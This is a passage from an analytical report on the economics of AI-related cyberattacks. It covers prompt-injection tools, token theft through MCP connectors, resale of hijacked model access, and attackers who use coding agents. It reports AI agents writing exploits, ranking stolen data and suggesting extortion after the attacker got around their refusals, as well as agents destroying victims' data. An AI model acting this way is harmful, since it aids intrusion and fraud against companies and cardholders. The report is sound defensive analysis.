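| $200 | 1 | 770 | 30,000 |
| $5,000 | 1 | 31 | 613 |

If each success earns the attacker $3, an email brings in 0.3 cents on average and costs half a cent, so sending more increases the loss. A web page works better for such small payments because agents come to it and each extra visit costs the attacker almost nothing, but he would still need 50 payments a month to cover a subscription.

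A single $5,000 payment would cover the subscription for 33 months. But a subscriber who sent only 31 emails would usually lose his money, because he would have about a 3% chance of any success. The owner of the PayPal page might not have kept the $5,000, since a payment company can identify the account holder and may reverse the transfer. The password thieves Herley describes depended on money mules for the same reason.

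The subscription price therefore keeps few people out. Whether a subscriber makes money depends much more on how often agents follow the hidden instructions and how many successful attacks the subscriber can turn into cash. Nobody has measured either for these tools.

### What the price proves

An advertised price shows what a seller hopes to get. Proofpoint did not report sales, subscriber numbers or renewals. Renewal figures would be the most useful evidence, because a criminal who earned nothing in the first month would presumably cancel.

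A seller can make money even if none of his customers do. Ten subscribers would pay him $1,500 a month, and a language model can write new versions of the hidden text for almost nothing. The customers also take on the work of cashing out and much of the risk of arrest. Someone with an effective tool might therefore prefer to rent it out, but so would someone whose tool didn't work. As in Akerlof's used-car market, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the tool works before paying, and he can hardly sue for a refund.

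Criminals who buy tools on underground forums have some protection against being cheated. *AI in the underground*, the security company Sophos' account of forum discussions in early 2026, describes customer reviews and arbitration of disputes. One seller of an AI hacking tool had faced complaints, all apparently settled. But Sophos had not verified what the advertised tools could do, and it found sellers using AI labels to market older products whose new features mainly added convenience. One forum administrator described a tool in almost the same words as a public post from the day before. Some forum members distrusted AI altogether. None of the products Sophos described was an injection generator, so its findings show that advertisements for criminal AI tools can be unreliable, but not whether injection generators work.

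The price is also odd because low-skill attackers can copy published examples for free. A subscriber would be paying for convenience, such as having the tool hide the text and format the calendar invitation correctly. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect some customers to be unable or unwilling to do even this themselves.

### An early market or a method with few paying uses

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It reasons that agents, once too unreliable to carry out an attacker's instructions, are now capable enough to be worth hijacking, and that criminals are using AI to cut their costs. The forum advertisements fit this view, as do the ten repositories in the Zscaler case and the 24 attempts hidden in one scam advertisement. Sophos also saw criminal recruiters looking for people skilled at writing prompts. If attackers change methods only when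 an old one stops making money, they could go a long time without using this one and then adopt it quickly.

Attackers seem to lack a way to earn money from injections on web pages. Cost can hardly be what has held them back, because copying an injection onto a page was already almost free. Many agents that browse the web cannot make payments or reach anything worth stealing, and an attacker usually can't tell in advance which ones can. Nakibly and Babo found few hidden attacks on GitHub, which supports this explanation. The Instagram thieves, by contrast, already had buyers, and they stole thousands of usernames within weeks.

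The evidence from 2026 points more to a cheap method with few profitable uses than to a thriving market. That could change if companies let agents spend more money and hold more credentials, even if the criminals' tools don't improve. Cheaper tools for generating hidden instructions would make much less difference.

Fraudsters who already know how to get paid may be the first to profit reliably from hidden instructions. The glasses seller had a working shop and needed an AI checker only to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 also found an imitation of a popular betting site, and Zscaler found one of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Both imitations contained hidden or inconspicuous text instructing AI systems to recommend them as the real sites. These fraudsters don't need an agent that can make payments, because people who trust the AI's recommendation pay them directly.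 If an AI checker approves a scam advertisement, the shopper loses money and the advertising platform still collects its fee, even though the platform could have prevented the loss more easily than the shopper.

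## Break-ins through the connections between AI tools and company systems

An attacker who hides instructions on a web page gains nothing unless a model follows them. Attackers can avoid that uncertainty by targeting the software that connects a company's AI tools to its other systems. These connectors hold access tokens, and a stolen copy usually works as well as the original. Attackers used this route to reach customers of the American software company Salesloft in 2025 and of the German web host Mittwald in 2026, without having to manipulate a model in either case.

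### Eight days inside a German web host

Many of Mittwald's customers are agencies that run websites for their own clients. Mittwald offered them an MCP server, a program that lets AI assistants use a company's systems through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. After a customer signed in once, an assistant could create a project, set up a database or change a setting on the customer's behalf. The server needed a token with the customer's own permissions to do this.

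In October 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in the server and read customers' tokens. Martin (2026) reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the intruder compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days. He first tested the flaw on 21 October, while companies were rushing to repair a serious weakness in the programming language PHP. From 23 October he posed as an ordinary customer, opened test accounts and tried some simple attacks. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later, according to David (2026) in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*. Most of the effort of finding a working method probably went into those days of preparation, and repeating the method then took very little time.

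Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, so the intruder may have reached the 56 projects with far fewer tokens. An agency's clients could lose data through an MCP server they had never heard of. *Mittwald gehackt*, by the rival host Cyberdine Systems, explained that two-factor authentication would not have protected them because a token stands for a completed login. Cyberdine also wrote that Mittwald had found signs in some projects that someone had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald found no customer data published online, and nobody has reported what, if anything, the intruder earned.

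Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, believed that the intruder had used AI tools because the logs showed only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer, but an ordinary script is just as fast. Martin asked the company how it had distinguished AI tools from a script and got no immediate answer, and Mittwald has offered no other evidence. The difference matters to the economics of an attack because writing a script requires knowing the steps, whereas an AI agent might supply that knowledge to a beginner. The diversions and the days spent imitating a customer suggest patience and some skill, but they don't show whether that skill came from the intruder or from an AI tool.

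Mittwald has not explained the flaw either. It promised a detailed account for the week of 9 November, but KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that none had appeared by the 13th, and none seems to have appeared since. The account would help other companies judge their own risk. If the mistake was in Mittwald's own code, the method probably works nowhere else, but a mistake in a shared MCP library could open other companies' servers to anyone who learned of it.

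On 20 October, a day before the intruder's first test, the maintainers of an official MCP toolkit disclosed five flaws in its shared code, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). One could send a client's answers to a different client, and another made servers accept tokens issued for a different service. For three of the five, operators had to change their own code or settings as well as install the update. Nobody has linked these flaws to Mittwald, although the timing may look suspicious.

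Mittwald could have prevented the loss most easily, since customers couldn't see the flaw. It might also have limited the damage by issuing tokens that were read-only or restricted to one project. After the break-in, it kept the MCP server switched off and referred customers to its command-line tool, so the server had apparently been more of a convenience than a necessity. Customers had to do much of the cleanup, including replacing all the credentials for outside services that they had stored in their projects.

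The attackers returned on the night of 11–12 November through a flaw in Mittwald's public website. Mittwald found no sign that they had reached internal systems, but it shut customers out of the control panel for a second time. This attack did not involve AI connectors, which add to the weaknesses a company already has.

### One supplier's keys to 700 organisations

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests, and Drift held a token for each connection.

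A thief stole these tokens in 2025. According to the investigation summaries in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, he had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June, downloaded code and added a guest user. He then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and found the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat researchers, describes how he used them between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce records. He then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which the researchers believed was his main aim. He also opened a very small number of email accounts that their owners had connected to Drift.

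Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Larsen later told The Record (*Salesloft*) that there were at least 700 victims. By September, only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News. Many of the others may still have been investigating, or may have seen no reason to announce it.

Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Tenable were among those that did confirm it. All five sell security, but their defences could do little against a thief using a token they had granted to a supplier. The thief mostly took information from support tickets, according to The Record. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) listed the stolen data as business contacts, sales account information and basic case data. Such records are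 worth little to most criminals, except for tickets in which a customer has pasted a password or token while asking for help. Several companies warned customers to treat anything they had shared this way as stolen.

This thief was not a low-skill attacker. Over about five months, he moved from stored code to a cloud system and then to hundreds of customers. He hid behind anonymising services and deleted traces of his searches, though the main logs remained intact.

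Some of the work was much easier, however. Exporting records with a valid token is an ordinary function of the software, and a beginner could have done it if somebody had sold him the tokens. Getting in may also have been easy, and would have taken money but no skill if the thief bought his access. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how he got into its GitHub account. According to the final summary of the investigation, he used the company's GitHub access tokens, but the summary doesn't explain how he obtained them. A beginner would have struggled with the months between the break-in and the exports, when the thief had to work out what Salesloft's systems contained and where Drift kept its customers' keys.

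At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for Aim's researchers, two people working full time on the theft for five months would have cost about $167,000, or roughly $240 for each of 700 organisations. Breaking into a company like Cloudflare directly would presumably cost far more.

Holding all the keys in one place also helped the defenders. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token at once. This would have taken weeks if each of the 700 companies had had to cancel its own. But customers still had to cancel any keys they managed themselves for connecting Drift to other services, and nobody could recover the data the thief had already copied.

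Afterwards, Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of internet addresses. Customers might have made stolen tokens harder to use by accepting them only from those addresses, although the thief had access to Drift's own cloud systems and might have been able to use them from there. Hundreds of customers would each have had to set up this restriction, while Salesloft had only one store of keys to guard, so Salesloft is the most likely least-cost avoider, whatever its contracts oblige it to pay.

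### Why a break-in can pay without getting cheaper

If either attack was worthwhile, it was because one flaw gave access to so much. In the earlier formula, a connector turns the cost of breaking in from a repeat cost (c) into a fixed cost (F).

Suppose an intruder gets $10,000 from one victim in twenty and nothing from the others, and spends $10 copying and searching each victim's data. He gains an average of $490 per victim before the cost of breaking in. The table shows his total gain if breaking in costs $20,000 or the $167,000 estimated for Drift. All the dollar amounts are invented. The victim counts come from Mittwald, Drift and a service that runs MCP servers for other companies. For simplicity, each project, organisation or server counts as one victim.

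| Victims that one break-in opens | Gain if breaking in costs $20,000 | Gain if breaking in costs $167,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$19,510 | −$166,510 |
| 56 | $7,440 | −$139,560 |
| 700 | $323,000 | $176,000 |
| 3,000 | $1,450,000 | $1,303,000 |

An attack on a single company loses money at either price, because the intruder needs 41 victims to cover a cost of $20,000 and 341 to cover $167,000. A supplier can therefore be much better defended than any of its customers and still be the more attractive target. Herley's targeted attackers had to look for rich victims because each victim took separate effort. An intruder who holds a supplier's keys can attack every customer, rich or poor, and use software to find the valuable ones.

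The table makes the attacker's prospects look somewhat better than they are. He may spend months on a supplier and never get in, and one alarm can end his access to all the supplier's customers. Selling hundreds of companies' data at once would probably also lower the price.

Ferry, in *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise*, showed that a configuration mistake at a popular MCP hosting service gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and put at risk the keys that many customers had stored there. A researcher found the flaw before any known criminal did, and the service fixed it quickly.

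A connector's developer can also abuse it. Postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email, and people downloaded it about 1,500 times a week. Its developer then added a line of code that sent a copy of every email, including password resets and invoices, to an outside address, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*. Adding that line took hardly any technical skill, but the developer first had to publish something useful enough for people to install and trust.

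None of this is unique to AI. Drift's tokens would have been just as useful to a thief if a simple scripted chat program had held them. Löw (2026) reported in *Zeabur stellt Betrieb nach zwei Datenlecks ein* that Zeabur, a platform that runs other companies' software, leaked data on 321,810 accounts and 3.2 million stored settings, where programs often keep passwords and keys. Zeabur closed after this and an earlier leak, so in this case the supplier itself bore a heavy loss.

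AI assistants give companies a reason to build more connectors and to give them wide permissions, because an assistant that can do only one thing is not very useful. Cyberdine Systems observed that people often connect an assistant with administrator rights because that raises the fewest questions during setup. Many owners also leave connectors unprotected. Trend Micro's *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors* counted 492 MCP servers that anyone on the internet could use without identifying themselves. Trend Micro's later report, *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*, found that the number of exposed servers had nearly tripled within months.

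On 2 September 2026 the US government added an MCP flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, apparently for the first time, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). The flaw was in LiteLLM, a program through which companies connect to many AI models at once. LiteLLM let requests through when its identity check failed. A flaw in widely used software helps attackers less than a supplier's store of keys does, because they still have to find and break into each company's copy separately, but it takes longer to repair.

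### AI computing as loot

Some intruders want only an AI service's computing power, not the data behind it. Running a large model costs money, so they can sell access to one that someone else pays for. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

Many owners have left their models open to anyone. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

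Far fewer of the servers were useful to a thief. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Estimates of the total also depend heavily on date and method. A Censys study, *Ollama Drama*, identified only 10,600 servers with confidence, of which 1,500 answered a test question, while NewMaxx (2026) cited an estimate of 300,000 from the security company Cyera. Many of the owners are probably hobbyists, since 56% of the servers SentinelLABS counted were on telecom networks that include home connections.

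Slightly under half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools. If those tools had access to company files, a stranger could ask the model for the files. But a model's advertised ability to use tools does not show that the owner had connected it to anything worth stealing.

The models on these servers are worth little in themselves, since anyone can download them for free and most are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. A thief who uses the servers saves the cost of a computer and electricity, and avoids the staff and software that commercial providers use to detect abuse. Access to a commercial model is worth more because honest customers pay a list price for it.

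*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a shop that sold access to unprotected AI services. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI services and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks. They linked part of this activity to the shop's website, which offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price and took payment by PayPal or cryptocurrency. Automated programs searched for unprotected services, the group behind the shop tested what the programs found, and the shop sold access to the public. Attempts to use an exposed service typically began within hours of its appearance in public scan results.

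If thieves run up a $1,000 bill on a company's account and sell the computing at 40–60% off the list price, they may take in $400 to $600. By Herley's account, stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. The discounts are advertised prices, and Pillar did not report how much the shop sold, but even at a much lower price, the thieves would keep an unusually large share of what the victim loses.

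Stolen model access is easy to turn into money because the buyer uses it up immediately. A provider can't take back an answer that a model has already written, whereas Meta can take back a stolen username and a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer. The thief therefore needs no money mule. He also doesn't have to read the victim's files or find a buyer who cares about the victim, since one company's access to a model is as good as another's. He can sell the access in small amounts to many customers. Payment is more vulnerable, which is presumably why the shop took cryptocurrency as well as PayPal.

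His sales stop if the account reaches a spending cap or an accountant notices the bill. Buyers won't pay more than the list price, so stolen access loses value as models of a given ability become cheaper. Some intruders use the stolen computing to mine cryptocurrency instead, which requires no buyer for the computing but usually earns little. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz recorded attacks on decoy AI services in which intruders stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency.

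Other intruders seem to want access to company systems more than computing power. By late January 2026, 60% of the attack traffic Pillar recorded came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, which can give access to a company's files and databases. Cohen and Fogel thought this group was preparing to move further into the networks it found.

Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, argued that compromising AI systems no longer takes technical skill because people can buy the access. This is true of access to computing power, but someone who buys cheap use of a model has not broken into the company that pays for it, and he still has to find a way to profit from its output. The main attraction for a low-skill attacker may be that no provider knows who he is or can close his account, which lowers his expected penalty (R) as well as his costs. At least one novice who broke into companies used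 other people's AI installations.

The owner of an exposed server could prevent this by requiring a login. A company that pays per use for a commercial model has good reason to do so, because it is billed for whatever strangers use. The owner of an open Ollama server loses only some electricity and may never notice, even if strangers use the machine to write thousands of phishing emails. That owner has as little reason to act as the computer users in Varian's example.

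## A novice who broke into 14 companies with his own AI agents

In the first half of 2026, a young man with little apparent skill broke into at least 14 companies by typing short, vague instructions to AI coding agents. He ran the agents himself, so the attacks didn't depend on whether his victims had agents of their own. Attacks have therefore become cheaper even against companies without agents, and any estimate of how much a company's insecure agent helps attackers has to start from that lower cost.

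The intruder had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the security researchers at OALABS and used it as a base. The friend copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory held records of more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including the intruder's instructions and the agents' reasoning, according to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

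Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reported that he did most of the hacking through Claude, often typing no more than "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. Some of this work involved N-days, flaws that were already public and that the owners could presumably have fixed by installing updates. Claude refused nine times and Codex once, but he got around most of the refusals. Both models were at least a generation old by then.

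Cline's intruder copied a published method but apparently had to work out for himself why it failed at first, whereas this attacker left that kind of work to Claude. He is still a low-skill attacker, defined as someone who cannot build a new attack unaided, but that definition is a weaker guide to what he can do now that help is so easy to get.

The attacker's agents came from a stolen Claude installation, which a software developer had used to design websites. He got into the developer's machine on 2 February and copied the whole server two weeks later. His directory also contained other people's Claude installations, so he seems to have stolen them routinely. Somebody else presumably paid for the computing, so the attacks would have taken his time but almost no money.

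He was careless about hiding his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to it while investigating a possible break-in on one of his machines. He ran the agents on a stranger's server, where the owner could find all of this. The agents gave him technical ability without the caution that experienced criminals learn, so his expected penalty (R) may have been higher than theirs.

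He also asked how to make money. Claude estimated the value of what he had taken and ranked the companies in a report called "Goldmine". The agents refused more often at this stage than at any other, but he eventually got a list of strategies that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. The logs contain no evidence that he earned anything, though he could have sold data or received a ransom without mentioning it to an agent. Claude's estimate didn't mean that anyone would buy the data, and Herley's account of cybercrime suggests that an amateur would get stuck trying to turn stolen data into money.

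### Two experiments by RAND

One attacker's success does not show what most amateurs could do. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found little benefit. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the trial's differences were generally too small to rule out chance. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the chatbots helped them get started more than finish.

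RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The instructions required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and were mostly unsuccessful. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier for an Instagram thief, eight hours of work would have cost $160.

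The researchers concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. They thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Earlier the same month, OALABS had published its account of a novice doing so.

In the second experiment, RAND changed the models, replaced chatbots with an agent that could act, and had its own staff supervise instead of recruiting new novices. The results therefore show what the agent can do with simple instructions, but not how many beginners would install it, persist and recognise when it had gone wrong. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so its time and cost were lower than they would have been on a fresh target. Sperisen and colleagues took this head start as a warning about systems that owners have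 only partly repaired after a break-in.

The most important limit, which RAND stressed, is that nobody was defending the systems. The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Real companies may notice an intruder and shut him out, and they can use AI to do so. Every exercise also has a solution, whereas a company with well-maintained systems may have no hole that the agent can find in an hour. RAND recommended that future tests include active defenders, although this would make the tests much more expensive.

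The UK institute's own tests have the same limitation, but they show how much the choice of model affects cost. The Decoder reported that one attempt at a simulated 32-step network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model may cost more per success if it fails more often, but even $85 per attempt would deter few criminals.

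### What banned accounts reveal about skill

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

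Technical sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill would account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components. If skill still determined what an attacker could get from a model, the correlation should be much higher.

Both results warrant caution. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from those it had banned because it had enough detail about what their users did. The sample therefore leaves out attackers it never caught and banned accounts with too little detail. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring also gives more points for agentic tools such as Claude Code, so a shift towards those tools could raise scores by itself. However, the researchers found no significant difference in overall risk between users of different interfaces.

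Claude graded the users' skill from their instructions and use of tools. This is difficult when an agent does most of the work, because a terse instruction may come from a beginner or from an expert in a hurry. Random grading errors would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Studying only banned users would have the same effect if it left out the least capable. An account can also have more than one user, as when the OALABS attacker used the same Claude installation as the developer he robbed.

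The figures on what the accounts' users asked for depend less on the scoring. Of these users, 67% used the model to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network. Most were therefore still using AI to prepare attacks rather than to run them. That had begun to change by the second half of the year, when requests to build tools fell by 12% and requests to look up accounts inside a network rose by 9%. In a later threat report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos researchers studied AI sessions that other hackers had accidentally exposed and also found people of all skill levels using AI.

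The analysis shows that more people are attempting serious attacks with AI, but not that more of them are making money, because Anthropic's score does not measure income.

### What attackers earned

The Israeli company Gambit Security has recovered the records of several groups with clearer commercial aims. In August 2026 it described a ransomware gang called Aur0ra, which broke into companies with help from an AI agent in the programming tool Cursor. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimated that the agent made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026). At those speeds, a ten-day job would take about seven or eight days. That helps an established gang, but the OALABS attacker gained far more, since he probably could not have done the job at all without his agents.

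Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reported ten victims in Gambit's study and noted that the agent's attempts did not always succeed. Another security company, CloudSEK, found activity by the same gang against more than twenty organisations. Four of them later appeared on the gang's extortion site, according to UltraViolet Cyber. Gangs usually list victims who have refused to pay, so those four probably paid Aur0ra nothing. The others may have paid, or the gang may never have demanded money from them.

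AI also helped attackers decide what to steal. A suspected ransomware operator asked Claude which of one victim's databases mattered most, and Claude pointed to the live production database and the store of client documents, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. Carlini and colleagues had expected models to take over this laborious sorting of victims' files. The same article describes an operation called Zerofot, which searched the internet for files exposed by mistake and collected 2,975 working keys and credentials from 1,742 machines in seven weeks. Some were keys to AI services, and stolen access to a model is easy to resell.

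The strongest evidence that AI-run attacks can pay comes from a campaign against online retailers that began in July 2026. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed it from the attacker's server. The attacker ran three freely available agent programs, typed only a few instructions per target, and stole at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. Between 10 and 15 September he launched 105 attacks and got some access to at least 27 companies. Gambit confirmed parts of this from the stolen data and malicious code on live websites, but relied on the agents' own reports for others. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, added that 79% of the cards belonged to Americans.

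The $25 in both titles is the average cost of scanning one target for weaknesses, not of successfully breaking in. Scans ranged from about $3 to $79. Sela estimated the total cost of AI models at $12,000 to $18,000, or $444 to $667 for each of the 27 companies. The true average is lower because the attacker had broken into other companies before September.

The models cost two or three cents per card. If the attacker also worked full time for the seven weeks this spending covers, at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a security researcher, his total cost would be at most about $45,000, or 7.5 cents per card. Even at that cost, he did not need to earn much from each card. He was probably not a novice, since his short instructions named specific technical goals.

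It is unknown whether he earned it. Criminals offered more than 142 million stolen card records for sale in 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025*, so his 600,000 would have added less than half a percent to a year's supply. Recorded Future, which sells fraud detection, also says that 75% of compromised cards are identified before any fraud occurs. If banks cancelled three quarters of his cards in time, the rest would have to bring in an average of 30 cents each to cover his costs. That still seems achievable, even if he could cash out only a small share of them.

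In November the security company SOCRadar found another exposed server, which someone had used to run two of the same agent programs against payment companies. The attacker took 737,793 card numbers, 400,250 of them unexpired, from three processors, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). SOCRadar had not seen the numbers offered for sale. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* that 24 scans cost $75.77, or $3.16 each, about an eighth of the average in the retail campaign. The later attacker mainly used DeepSeek's cheap models, which may explain much of the difference. The $75.77 covers only the search for weaknesses, so the thefts will have cost more.

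All these records survive because someone left them on a machine investigators could reach, so they exclude careful attackers, who may well earn more. Spending is also better documented than income, because model providers send itemised bills and buyers of stolen cards do not.

Victims can lose much more than an attacker gains, partly because agents make destructive mistakes. At an Australian energy utility, Claude uploaded altered settings to a firewall, which then became unreachable. In the retail campaign, an agent meant to remove traces of the attack destroyed a victim's data. The attacker gained nothing from this damage, and he may not have known enough to prevent it.

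### How much a company's own agent adds

If a criminal can use his own AI to break into a company for a few hundred dollars or less, an insecure agent at that company may not leave the company much worse off. He will choose the more profitable attack, so the company's agent adds only the difference between his best attack with it and his best attack without it.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of stolen supplier keys, an intruder gets $10,000 from one company in twenty and nothing from the rest, an average of $500 per break-in. If he uses his own AI, spends $25 per attempt and succeeds one time in four, each break-in costs him $100. The retail campaign would give roughly the same figure if the whole attack cost no more than a scan. Hijacking a company's agent by email costs $5 per success at the earlier invented rates of half a cent per email and one success in a thousand.

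| The company | His gain without the agent | His gain with it | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an open hole, and its agent can reach the same data | $400 | $495 | $95 |
| Has an open hole, and its agent can see only delivery dates | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Has an open hole that leads to data worth $50 on average | $0 | $495 | $495 |
| Has no hole that he can find | $0 | $495 | $495 |

The first company is already an easy target, and securing its agent would save it very little until it closed the hole. The third company's hole is not worth using, because a break-in costs more than the data behind it would bring in, but its agent can reach something more valuable, such as mail or customer records that another company hosts. The fourth has done its maintenance, and its agent is the only way in.

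If the attacker's AI became eight times cheaper, as the gap between the two card thefts suggests it might, a break-in would cost him $12.50, and the agent would add only $7.50 to his profit at the first company. At the third, exploiting the hole would now be worthwhile but earn him only $37.50, so the agent would still add $457.50. At the fourth, it would still add $495. Cheaper attack tools make insecure agents matter less at badly maintained companies without reducing the danger at well-maintained ones.

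The earlier incidents mostly resemble the last two rows. A novice who pointed Claude at Meta's servers would probably not have found an unpatched flaw that let him reset Instagram passwords, but the support assistant let him do it on request. A scan of a Copilot customer's own computers would not have reached mail on Microsoft's servers, but EchoLeak could have. Cline is less clear-cut. The weakness that led from its bot to the publishing tokens was conventional, but without the bot an outsider would have needed another way to reach it. The OALABS attacker's victims, by contrast, had holes he could find without using any agent of theirs, and many small firms probably do too.

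Fewer companies belong in the fourth row than their owners may believe. In the retail campaign, some of the flaws were apparently in the victims' own websites, so no vendor would ever issue an update to fix them. The agents also looked for whatever weakness each site had, so the way in differed for most victims. Florêncio and Herley thought careless people were fairly safe if they were careless in different ways. An agent that works out a different attack for each victim removes much of that protection, at least for companies whose weaknesses anyone on the internet can reach.

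However, the table assumes that nobody is watching for attacks. If an attacker's AI probes a company's website for hours, the security team may notice and stop it before it gets in. A hijacked agent may be harder to notice because it acts with permissions the company gave it, through systems it uses every day. At a company with good monitoring, probing the website may therefore fail when hijacking the agent would succeed, so the agent again matters most where security is otherwise strong.

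Criminals have limited time, so as long as AI can break into plenty of retailers' websites within hours, a thief has little reason to learn which company's assistant can make payments or what wording it will obey. This may partly explain why searches of the web and GitHub have found so few serious attempts to hijack agents. As companies fix the security flaws that are easier to exploit, more attackers may find agents worth attacking.

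## Experiments that measure what it costs to hijack an agent

Tests of AI agents usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. An attacker cares more about the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate (c/p in the earlier formula). If an attempt costs one cent and works 10% of the time, each success costs 10 cents. If the vendor cuts the rate to 0.1%, each success costs $10, which is a hundred times as much but still very little to someone who hopes to steal a payment.

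| Success rate | Cost per success at one cent a try | Chance of at least one success in 15 tries | Chance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.10 | 79% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | $1 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | $10 | 1.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | $100 | 0.15% | 10% |

The last two columns assume that every try has the same chance of working, regardless of earlier failures.

### When a lower success rate is enough

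A cost of $10 per success deters attackers who earn less than $10 from each success. The helpdesk fraudster who can sell only one in twenty of his $200 accounts averages $10 per account, so he would just break even. But an attacker who seeks payments of $5,000 and keeps one in twenty averages $250 per success. At one cent a try, he makes money as long as more than one in 25,000 tries succeeds.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces how much an attacker can expect to gain from each company, but not his average profit per try. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker seeking $5,000 gains an average of 24 cents per try, whether he makes 15 tries or 15,000. If the company blocks him after 15, he can expect only $3.60 from it and would need 42 companies to recover the price of a $150 tool. A limit therefore works well against someone who has paid for a tool or wants one particular victim, but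 does little to stop someone who copied a free method and sends a few emails to each of thousands of companies.

A low success rate protects an agent much more when failed attempts can be detected. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. An attacker would succeed before the alarm about 92% of the time against an agent with a 10% success rate, but only 9% of the time against one with a 0.1% rate, because he would usually fail many more times first. An alarm may also help investigators find him, which raises his expected penalty (R). Success rates don't measure the chance of detection or the penalty. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, propose other measures, including how long an owner takes to contain an attack.

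### What people achieved in public competitions

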